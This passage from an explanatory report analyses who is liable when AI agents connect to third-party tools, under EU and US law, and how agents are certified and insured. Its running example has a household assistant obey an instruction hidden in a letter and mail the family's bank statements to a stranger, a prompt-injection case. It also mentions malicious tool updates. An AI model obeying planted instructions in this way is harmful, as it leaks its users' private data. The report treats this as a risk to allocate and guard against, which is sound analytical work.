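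The argument against liability rests on the recitals, under which a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component. A host that supports MCP makes connections possible, and a ranked list of tools looks like a recommendation. The host maker may never have heard of the archive tool. A web browser also loads material from strangers, and few people would call every web page a component of the browser.

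However, the limits in the recitals concern consent, which matters only when a third party connects the component. When an agent searches for, picks and connects to a tool unprompted, the host maker's own product makes the connection, so a court could find that the maker integrated the tool and needed nobody's consent. The comparison with a browser is also imperfect, because a person usually chooses which site to visit, and the directive does not treat mere information as a product.

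A maker's liability also depends on how it presents its product. The recitals give the example of a television sold as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company's website. The television's maker is liable for defects in the app, even though the buyer installed it later. A host maker that advertises "an assistant that finds the right tool for any job" has arguably made the same kind of promise.

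The result would probably depend on how the tool arrived:

| How the tool arrived | Is it within the host maker's control? |
|---|---|
| The user typed in the address of a tool server | Probably not, because the maker only made the connection possible |
| The host suggested several tools and the user picked one | Unclear, because a suggestion resembles a recommendation |
| The user picked from a directory that the maker reviews and advertises as part of the product | Probably, although the maker could call its directory a recommendation |
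| The agent found the tool and connected to it without asking | Probably, because the maker's own software did it |

Control could also be read more broadly, because the directive's definition includes a manufacturer's ability to supply updates to its product. Read literally, this could put every tool connected to an updatable host within the host manufacturer's control, but the limits on consent would then have almost no effect. Germany's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), avoided this reading. It made the product's manufacturer liable for a component only if the manufacturer had integrated or connected it, or had agreed to a third party doing so. Wendehorst calls the definition of control one of the directive's weak points. Until the EU's Court of Justice rules on it, national courts could interpret it differently.

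Reviewing tools may therefore make a host maker look more like a company that authorises them. But skipping review to avoid liability would be risky, because the assistant itself can be defective. In deciding whether it is, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it and its ability to acquire new features. According to the recitals, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The family could therefore argue that a safe assistant would have copied the records before letting an unfamiliar tool overwrite them. That argument would work even if the maker did not control the tool.

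### Free tools and text-only skills

The directive does not apply to free open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing software in a public repository does not count as commercial activity, but charging for it does, as does requiring personal data in exchange, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A manufacturer that builds a volunteer's software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software, but the volunteer cannot.

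Applied to the archive tool's bug, these rules give four results:

| | Tool within the host maker's control | Tool outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial publisher | Publisher and host maker are both liable | Publisher is liable |
| Volunteer open-source publisher | Host maker is liable | Nobody is liable for the tool's defect |

In the last case, the family would have to show that the assistant itself was defective, or rely on ordinary negligence law. This case could be common because many tool servers come from individuals.

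Skills raise a further problem because most of those on ClawHub contain only written instructions. The recitals exclude information and the content of digital files from the definition of a product, so a publisher could argue that its skill, like an e-book, is not a product. The family could reply that an agent carries out a skill's instructions much as a computer runs a program. Even if the publisher's argument succeeded, the skill could still be a component, since components include any intangible item. The host maker might then be liable for a skill within its control, but if the skill were outside that control, its publisher would not be liable.

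A publisher may also be based outside the EU. The family can then claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU, but a free download may have neither. A business that distributes the tool is liable if it can't identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the family's request. A verified GitHub account is not enough to identify a company, so a commercial registry would need its publishers' legal names and addresses. A marketplace that merely connects buyers and sellers has this duty only if an average consumer would think the tool came from the marketplace or from a seller it controls.

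After a host maker pays the family, it can normally try to recover money from the publisher. The directive lets the host maker waive that right by agreement with a small software company. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reported in an August 2026 update that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows such agreements. With or without the rule, the agreement has to exist before the harm occurs, and a publisher whose tool an agent has just discovered usually has no agreement with the host maker.

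### If the bank statements leak

The family could claim almost nothing under the directive for the leaked statements, even if they could prove that every product involved was defective. A leak does not destroy or corrupt data, and neither a loss of privacy nor a purely financial loss is enough for a claim. The main exception is a leak that causes a medically recognised psychological injury.

The family would instead rely mostly on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and to processors, which handle the data for them. In a 2023 case against Austria's postal service, the Court of Justice held that a claimant must prove a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a link between them. Later that year, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the court ruled that fear of misuse can count as damage. It also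 ruled that a successful attack does not by itself show that the controller's security was poor, but that the controller must prove its security was adequate.

| Party | Likely position under the GDPR | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Controller, if it decides how the assistant handles the papers | Its security was appropriate to the risk |
| Host maker and model developer | Processors, if they receive the papers on the deployer's behalf | They followed instructions and met their own duties |
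| Operator of a remote tool | Processor or controller | It was not responsible for the leak |
| Publisher of a local tool | Usually neither, because it never receives the papers | The GDPR does not apply to it |
| Registry operator | Usually neither | It handled only information about tools |
| Family | Exempt, because it was managing its own household | None needed |

The strongest claim is probably against the deployer, because it gave the assistant private data, letters from strangers and a mail tool in one session, a combination already well known to be dangerous. If the mail tool worked as described, its publisher would have a good defence under ordinary negligence law as well. A publisher that deliberately planted the instruction would not have that defence, but the family would first have to find that publisher.

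If a thief used the statements to make a payment the family never authorised, EU payment rules would generally require the family's bank to refund it, unless the family had been grossly negligent. If the assistant itself made the payment, it would be harder to decide whether the payment was authorised, because the family had given the assistant authority to act for them.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove and might have helped with a leak. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026)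 interviewed one of the supporters of new rules, Brando Benifei, about how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI system.

### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The AI Act sets safety duties but does not decide who compensates a victim. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents fall under the existing definitions of AI systems and models. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Sorting a family's paperwork is probably not a high-risk use, but deciding whether the family qualifies for a loan would be.

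The European Commission's *Article 25*, which reproduces the text as amended in 2026, sets out who counts as the provider, the party mainly responsible for a high-risk system. If a lender adapted the household assistant to assess loan applicants, the lender would become the provider. The original provider would have to supply documentation, explain known failures and give the lender access for testing, unless it had clearly stated in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

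The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with each company that supplies tools for it, specifying the information, technical access and help the provider must receive. An agent can hardly negotiate one mid-task, so this rule favours tools the provider has approved in advance. Suppliers that publish tools under a free open-source licence are exempt. The lender could therefore use a volunteer's open-source tool without an agreement, but it would still have to meet its own duties, possibly with no help from the volunteer.

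These duties were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, is more likely to affect an ordinary assistant. Manufacturers must take due care that components from other suppliers, including free open-source ones, do not weaken the product's security. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they must tell whoever maintains it. Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027. Volunteers who publish software outside a business have no duties under it, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter ones.

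Neither act specifies how a manufacturer should check a component that its product finds automatically. A host could run some checks before connecting, such as looking up known vulnerabilities and comparing hashes, without human involvement. These checks could matter in court, because courts presume a product is defective under the Product Liability Directive if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once the Cyber Resilience Act applies, a family whose records were destroyed through an unchecked component might need to prove only that the host maker broke the rule.

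### Which countries are ready

An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and several countries will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into law and that twelve other countries had drafts. Five others, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

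A family in a country without the new law can't normally enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but the older rules did not cover destroyed data and left it unclear whether software by itself was a product. The family might have to seek compensation from the state for missing the deadline to adopt the directive.

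The national laws also differ. Manufacturers in most countries can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's draft does not allow this defence. The defence would be weak for prompt injection, since researchers have documented the problem for years. Denmark plans to hold distributors liable unless they show they were not negligent, which could matter to a commercial tool registry.

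### How US courts might treat the same losses

The United States has no federal equivalent of the directive. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. A claim for destroyed files also faces the economic loss rule, which in most states bars product liability claims for purely financial losses. A family would have to persuade the court that its digital records were property.

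Under the component parts doctrine, the supplier of a part is liable if the part was defective. The supplier of a sound part is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the part and the integration made the product defective. The archive tool's publisher could therefore be liable for the tool's bug. The mail tool's publisher would probably not be liable for the leak, because the tool worked and its publisher did not help choose the other tools.

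The doctrine is less helpful in deciding whether the host maker assembled the product. On the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in June 2026, Srinivasan pointed out that the doctrine assumes a fixed set of parts, while the developer of a coordinating agent may never have specified which ones it would use. She cites no case in which a court has dealt with this. The nearest rulings concern other products:

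| Case | Status | What the court held |
|---|---|---|
| O'Neil v. Crane (California, 2012) | Decided | A manufacturer is not liable for another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it helped substantially to create the harmful combination |
| Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries (US Supreme Court, 2019) | Decided, under maritime law | A manufacturer must sometimes warn users if its product requires a part that makes the whole dangerous |
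| Bolger v. Amazon (California, 2020) | Decided on appeal | An online marketplace can be strictly liable for another seller's product |
| Amazon v. McMillan (Texas, 2021) | Decided | A marketplace that never owned the product was not its seller |
| Mobley v. Workday (federal court, California, 2024) | Early ruling | Job applicants could pursue a claim that a software company had acted as employers' agent |
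| Garcia v. Character Technologies (federal court, Florida, 2025) | Early ruling | A mother could pursue product liability claims over a chatbot's design |

The two early rulings let the claims continue without deciding whether the companies were liable. O'Neil would help a host maker whose customer had installed the archive tool by hand. It would help less if the host had found and connected the tool itself, since the maker would then have helped combine the two products. DeVries suggests that a host maker may at least have to warn users, because the assistant can do little without outside tools.

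The two marketplace decisions show how much liability depends on the state. Amazon stored and shipped the products in both cases. The California court considered Amazon's role in the whole sale, while the Texas court considered who owned the product. A registry that only lists free tools does much less than Amazon did, so it would have a good defence in either state. A host maker that runs its own directory, hosts the tools and takes a share of the price would be closer to Amazon's position.

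### Negligence, agency and California's AB 316

In most US claims over a leak, the family would probably have to prove negligence, meaning that a company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused damage. The deployer is again the most likely defendant, because it could have limited where the mail tool sent messages. In federal court, the family must also show a concrete injury. The Supreme Court held in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) that only people whose misleading credit reports had gone to third parties could sue, not those whose reports had stayed in the company's files. Having its bank statements sent to a stranger would probably count as a concrete injury to the family.

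Agency law makes an employer liable for what its employees do at work, but the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a leading legal reference work, treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as a legal agent. A deployer therefore can't treat its assistant as a separate wrongdoer, though the family may still have to prove that the deployer itself was careless. The tax firm, by contrast, is a company that somebody hired. Clients are not usually liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but they can be liable for choosing the contractor carelessly. A deployer whose assistant used whichever tax agent came first in a search would be more exposed to liability than one that had checked the firm.

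California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The host maker therefore could not avoid liability by saying the agent chose the archive tool by itself. It could still dispute that its product caused the loss, argue that the loss was unforeseeable, or blame the publisher. Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which company loses the defence when three companies' systems interact. The wording seems to bar all three from using it, but does not divide the loss among them.

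### What contracts disclaim

Publishers of free tools often use the MIT Licence, which offers the software "as is", without warranty, and excludes the authors' liability. Commercial providers commonly cap their liability at what the customer paid over some period and exclude lost data and profits. The family may have accepted the deployer's terms without seeing the tool publisher's terms.

In the EU, none of these terms can defeat the family's claim under the Product Liability Directive. A term removing a consumer's rights over a data leak would probably fail too, under the GDPR or consumer law. Terms matter more for losses outside these laws. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reported that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses from its AI agent, and noted that the directive does not cover lost money.

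US courts are more willing to enforce such terms, especially between businesses. They generally do not let a seller disclaim strict liability for a consumer's physical injuries, but lost files and leaked documents rarely cause such injuries. A US family's claim could be capped at a few months' subscription fees or sent to arbitration.

A deployer could use its contract with the host maker to require it to keep records, report security flaws within a fixed time and pay for losses from tools that the host connected without permission. The deployer can't get such promises from a tool publisher it has never dealt with, so a host maker that allows open discovery may be promising to pay for mistakes made by publishers it doesn't know.

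### Five ways to divide the loss

Suppose the destroyed records cost €6,000 to restore. A court finds the publisher 50% at fault, the host maker 30% and the deployer 20%, but nobody can trace the publisher. The rule for dividing the loss then determines what the family receives:

| Rule | What the family receives | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pays its own share | €3,000 | Host maker €1,800, deployer €1,200 |
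| Joint liability | €6,000 | Either company, which can then seek a contribution from the other |
| Maker of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible | €6,000 | Host maker, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| Deployer answers for the agent | €6,000 | Deployer |
| Companies that followed a standard are protected | Between nothing and €6,000 | Any liable company that did not follow it |

Srinivasan's options include a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent (the host) is primarily responsible, joint liability, and proportional shares. She does not choose among them. The presumption would encourage the developer to check combinations of tools, keep records and restrict open discovery, all of which it can do better than anyone else. The best objection is that the developer controls neither the task nor the data. A general-purpose host might handle recipes well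 and tax papers badly, and its developer would be liable for the deployer's choice to use it for taxes.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs act on behalf of people and companies, and that those people and companies should have to meet objective standards such as reasonable care. Their argument covers both designers and users, and it offers a basis for holding deployers responsible. Applied to deployers, it would stop a firm from escaping a duty by giving the work to software instead of an employee, and it would encourage deployers to limit what their agents can reach. However, a deployer may be a shop with three employees that can't inspect a model or a tool server. A family that installs a free assistant is its own deployer, so under this rule it would have nobody else to claim from.

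Joint liability protects the victim best when one of the companies is bankrupt or impossible to find. It also encourages companies to work only with identifiable partners that can pay their share. But a small publisher could have to pay for an entire loss that it barely contributed to, and the richest company would often pay for the others' mistakes. The Bundesrat (2026), Germany's upper house of parliament, pointed to the new law's burden on manufacturers, especially component makers.

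Ohio has protected businesses that follow a security standard since 2018. A business there has a defence to certain claims over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A similar law for agents would reward companies for taking precautions, but it would be premature because no accepted standard covers combinations of tools that an agent assembles at runtime. Companies could follow the partial standards that exist and leave victims to bear the losses from risks those standards don't cover. The EU directive is much stricter, since obeying the law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

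When an agent discovers a tool by itself, the strongest case is for presuming that the host maker is liable unless it can show that the deployer or user overrode the maker's limits. The host maker is the only party that can see the tool, the other tools and the call before the damage happens. Following a recognised standard could count as evidence of care but would not guarantee immunity. A deployer that turned off safeguards or chose the tools itself should bear the loss instead.

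Volunteers would need an exemption like the EU's. A person who publishes a free receipt reader earns nothing from it and can't know which agents will use it, so the threat of a lawsuit might lead them to stop publishing. But with an exemption, a family that used free tools on a host also run by volunteers could lose its records and have no company to claim from.

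## Certifying and insuring the whole agent

Liability rules determine who pays after an agent causes harm. A company that buys or sells an agent also wants evidence beforehand that the whole agent is safe, and may look for it in a certificate or an insurance policy.

An agent's certificate can go out of date as easily as the approval of a single tool, and each additional tool makes this more likely. Bharti found that listings in the MCP Registry had an 11.9% chance of changing within 30 days. As a rough guide, if each of an agent's 20 tools independently had that chance, the probability that none changed would be 0.881²⁰, or about 8%. A buyer therefore needs to know what happens to a certificate when a tool changes.

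### What a certifier can examine

A certifier can examine the company's management process, the agent with a fixed set of tools, or the agent's rules for admitting new tools.

| What the certifier examines | Which of the five claims it supports | What happens when a tool changes |
|---|---|---|
| Management process | None directly, though a good process makes it likelier that somebody checks them | The certificate stays valid |
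| Agent with a fixed set of tools | Behaviour in combination, for the versions tested | The test no longer describes the agent in use |
| Rules for admitting tools | Whichever claims the rules check, including continued validity if the host repeats the checks | The certificate still applies if the host puts the new version through the same rules |

Certifying the admission rules would suit a changing agent best because, like the baler's conditional certificate, it would cover tools that nobody had chosen yet. An assessor could offer the household assistant tools that it ought to refuse, such as an unsigned copy of the mail tool, a receipt reader with an altered description, or a tool that completes a forbidden combination. If the host refused all 300 test tools, the assessor could be 95% confident that it would admit no more than about 1% of similar ones (the limit is roughly 3/n after n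 tests without a failure). But attackers would look for tools unlike those in the test, and even a perfect score would not show that the rules cover every danger.

No scheme appears to certify admission rules by themselves yet.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An accredited certification body first reviews the design and documents of the management system, then checks whether it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received a certificate.

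An auditor might confirm that a company has a procedure for approving new tools, but would not normally test whether its agent obeys an instruction hidden in a letter. Adding a tool does not affect the certificate as long as the company follows its procedures. The certificate is therefore better evidence that a company would notice and correct a problem than that its agent is safe.

### AIUC-1

The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certificate for agents themselves, in 2025. The July 2026 release has 51 requirements, covering subjects from customer data to catastrophic misuse. Outside auditors check the applicant company's controls, while AIUC tests the agent, reviews the results and issues the certificate, according to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial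 system. The auditors include Schellman, BSI and, since November 2026, Sensiba.

Most applicants need four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. They first decide which of their agents to submit, usually starting with the riskiest. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent has to be retested at least every three.

Several requirements concern tools. The company should restrict its agent to approved functions and MCP servers, check each call's parameters before running it, and log every call. Outside experts must test tool calls at least once a quarter, looking for unauthorised actions and access to restricted data.

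However, some of the most useful controls are optional. A company "may" watch for changes to a tool's definition after approval, scan skills for prompt injection, or require a person to approve sensitive calls. A certified agent could therefore lack the check that would detect a new instruction in an approved mail tool's description.

The standard also leaves a gap when a company adds a tool. Companies must document which changes need formal approval, and the listed examples include a different model, a material change to the agent's standing instructions, and any change that moves test scores by about 10%, but not a new tool. The supplier vetting requirement covers AI model providers but doesn't mention tool publishers. AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board was stricter and listed changes to tools and connected systems among the events that should trigger a reassessment. Under AIUC-1,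 a tool added the day after a quarterly test could apparently run for three months before the next one.

The code editor Cursor has AIUC-1 certification, but its customers can connect their own tool servers, so the combination that a particular customer runs may never have been tested. Moras writes in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, on the company's site, that Cursor's agents passed several thousand test scenarios in two rounds. The testers used a "representative enterprise configuration". AIUC acknowledges the problem, and told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not show that a specific deployment is properly configured.

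Other holders include the customer service company Intercom, the image generator Recraft (2025) and the automation company UiPath. The finance software company BlackLine joined them in November, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*.

Established bodies have begun to recognise the certificate. Since July 2026, certified companies have been able to display it in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Registry, where cloud providers publish security assessments, according to Lagonsin's *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (2026). The entry makes the certificate easier to find but repeats a result AIUC has already issued. In October, the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, launched a joint review with AIUC. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used audit of a service company's controls, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's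 New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

### Government frameworks and European standards

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports voluntary guidelines, shared protocols and research, including NIST's work on agent identity, but does not offer a certificate. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the government's framework, launched in January 2026, as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reported that a May update added advice and case studies on third-party agents and systems with several agents. A company can say it follows NIST's or Singapore's guidance without anyone having checked.

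The Agentic AI Foundation looks after MCP and A2A, but it does not appear to certify whole agents.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. Once the European Commission has formally cited such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching legal requirements. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025 and, like ISO/IEC 42001, concerns the provider's processes. For most high-risk uses, the act lets providers assess their own systems, so they will often comply without an outside tester.

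Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider could try to plan for new tools by describing in the first assessment which kinds its agent may add and what checks must come first. It is unclear whether authorities would accept a plan that does not name the tools.

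| Scheme | Who tests | What they test | How often | When a tool is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Accredited certification body | The company's management of AI | Every three years, with yearly checks | No new audit |
| AIUC-1 | Accredited auditor and AIUC | The company's controls and the agent's behaviour | Yearly audit, tests at least quarterly | The company decides whether the change needs approval |
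| NIST's initiative | Nobody | Nothing, as it offers guidance and research | Not applicable | No rule |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody, unless the company arranges it | The company applies the guidance itself | No fixed schedule | The company decides |
| Draft European standards | Usually the provider | Compliance with the AI Act | Before sale and after a substantial modification | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose |

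### When the applicant pays the certifier

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that the applicant chooses its auditor and decides what counts as the agent. An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. AIUC also has roles that could conflict. It writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it also helps applicants fix the gaps it finds.

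Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself and how many certified companies buy its insurance.

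Studies of older certificates show that these concerns are realistic. In a 2011 paper, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that had bought a privacy seal from TRUSTe with other popular sites, using a service that automatically tested whether sites sent spam or offered harmful downloads. The service rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

Edelman argues that untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a seal and that TRUSTe's checks were too weak to keep them out. The seal itself probably did not make the sites worse. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, which had stricter checks, were slightly more trustworthy than average. A certificate for agents that is easy to get could likewise attract the companies that most need to reassure customers, so a certifier should publish how many applicants fail.

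Buyers also need to check that retests take place. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission found that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual reviews in more than 1,000 cases. A buyer should ask for an agent's latest quarterly test result.

The best evidence on how to improve incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories, published in 2013. For about half of them, they made four changes:

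- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, compared with 59% in the repeat measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the trial does not show how much each one contributed.

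A scheme for agents could copy all four. Applicants could pay into a common fund that assigns the tester, and a second tester could repeat a random sample of scenarios. Repeating a software test should be cheaper than sending engineers back to measure a chimney's emissions. The comparison is weaker on measurement, because engineers agree on how to measure particles, while two honest testers might disagree about whether an agent's answer was safe.

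### How an insurer can vouch for an agent

An insurer vouches for an agent through the conditions and price of its policy. It might require an approved tool list, complete logs and a spending limit, charge more if one is missing, and refuse to cover an agent that can install any tool it finds. Unlike a certifier, the insurer has promised to pay if its judgement is wrong. But a policy shows only that the insurer expects premiums to exceed claims, and an unsafe agent can be profitable to insure if the premium is high enough.

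Insurers also have little experience to base their prices on. Suppose uncertified agents have a 1% chance each year of causing a €100,000 loss, and certified agents have a 0.5% chance. The expected losses are €1,000 and €500, so certification should lower the premium by about €500. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in its claims at the usual 5% significance level, an insurer would need to cover about 4,700 agents of each kind for a year, and many of them would change tools in that time.

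Some insurance for agents already exists. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says it is the first company with an active policy for such agents based on AIUC-1. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million in October 2026. It plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that could block calls could enforce its own conditions while the agent ran, much as a host does.

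Ordinary business policies, by contrast, increasingly exclude AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude harm from generative AI. In *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) reported that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injury and property damage, and through policies for professional mistakes. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence about AI risks, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers were removing AI coverage from policies faster than they were adding it.

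Insurance exclusions often apply to any loss "arising out of" AI. That wording could exclude a loss in which an agent played only a small part. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage.

Cyber insurance may not fill the gap. Insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack, and agents raise new questions about those definitions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). If the household assistant followed a hidden instruction and mailed out the bank statements, it would have used a mail tool it had permission to use, and nobody would have broken into a computer. A deployer should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers that case.

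### Why claims can arrive together

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because most customers are then unlikely to claim in the same year. Losses from agents that share a tool are not independent. If 1,000 deployers use the same summariser and its publisher releases a malicious version, all 1,000 could claim in the same week.

Suppose each deployer has a 1% chance of a €100,000 claim in a year. Let n be the number of deployers, p the chance of a claim and ρ the correlation between any two deployers' claims. The expected number of claims is np, or 10, whatever the correlation. The variance is:

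Var(N) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| How the risks are related | Expected claims | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 10 | 3.1 |
| Slightly related (ρ = 0.05) | 10 | 22.5 |
| One shared tool causes every claim (ρ = 1) | 10 | 99.5 |

If the risks were independent, the insurer would receive more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years, on average. If they all came from one shared tool, it would receive no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other, costing €100 million. Premiums that matched the expected losses would bring in only €1 million a year.

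Insuring more deployers does not solve the problem, because even at a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the number of claims always remains more than twice the expected number. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an error that caused thousands of losses at once.

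An insurer can cap its payments for any one event, buy reinsurance, or limit how many of its customers depend on the same tool. The last option requires an up-to-date list of each customer's tools. AIUC recommends that financial institutions and authorities track how many businesses share a model, platform or data source, and how long a faulty action would take to detect and reverse. Certificates can also create a shared risk, because if AIUC's tests miss a weakness, they may miss it in every agent that AIUC certifies and insures.

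### How to read a certificate

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every AI evaluation report six kinds of context: who the auditors were, what they examined, how they did it, what access they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the result. A buyer of an agent also needs to know about its tools and what happens after a failure. If the certificate has no fixed tool list, the buyer should ask for the agent's rules for admitting tools and for evidence that somebody tested those rules.

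| Item | What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The exact agent, its task, the data it can reach and its permissions | The certificate says only "the agent" or names the company |
| Tool list | Every tool in the test, or the tested rules for admitting others | Customers can add tools that the test did not include |
| Version | The versions of the model, host, tools and standard | The provider has changed the model since the test |
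| Date | The dates of the last full audit and the last retest | The provider shows the yearly certificate but not the latest quarterly result |
| Tester | Who ran the tests, what access they had and which tests the agent failed | The tester also helped design the safeguards |
| Payer | Who chose and paid the tester, and who profits if the agent passes | The certifier does not publish how many applicants fail |
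| Remedy | Who can suspend the certificate, who tells customers, and which losses the insurance covers up to what limit | The policy excludes AI, or pays the provider but not its customers |
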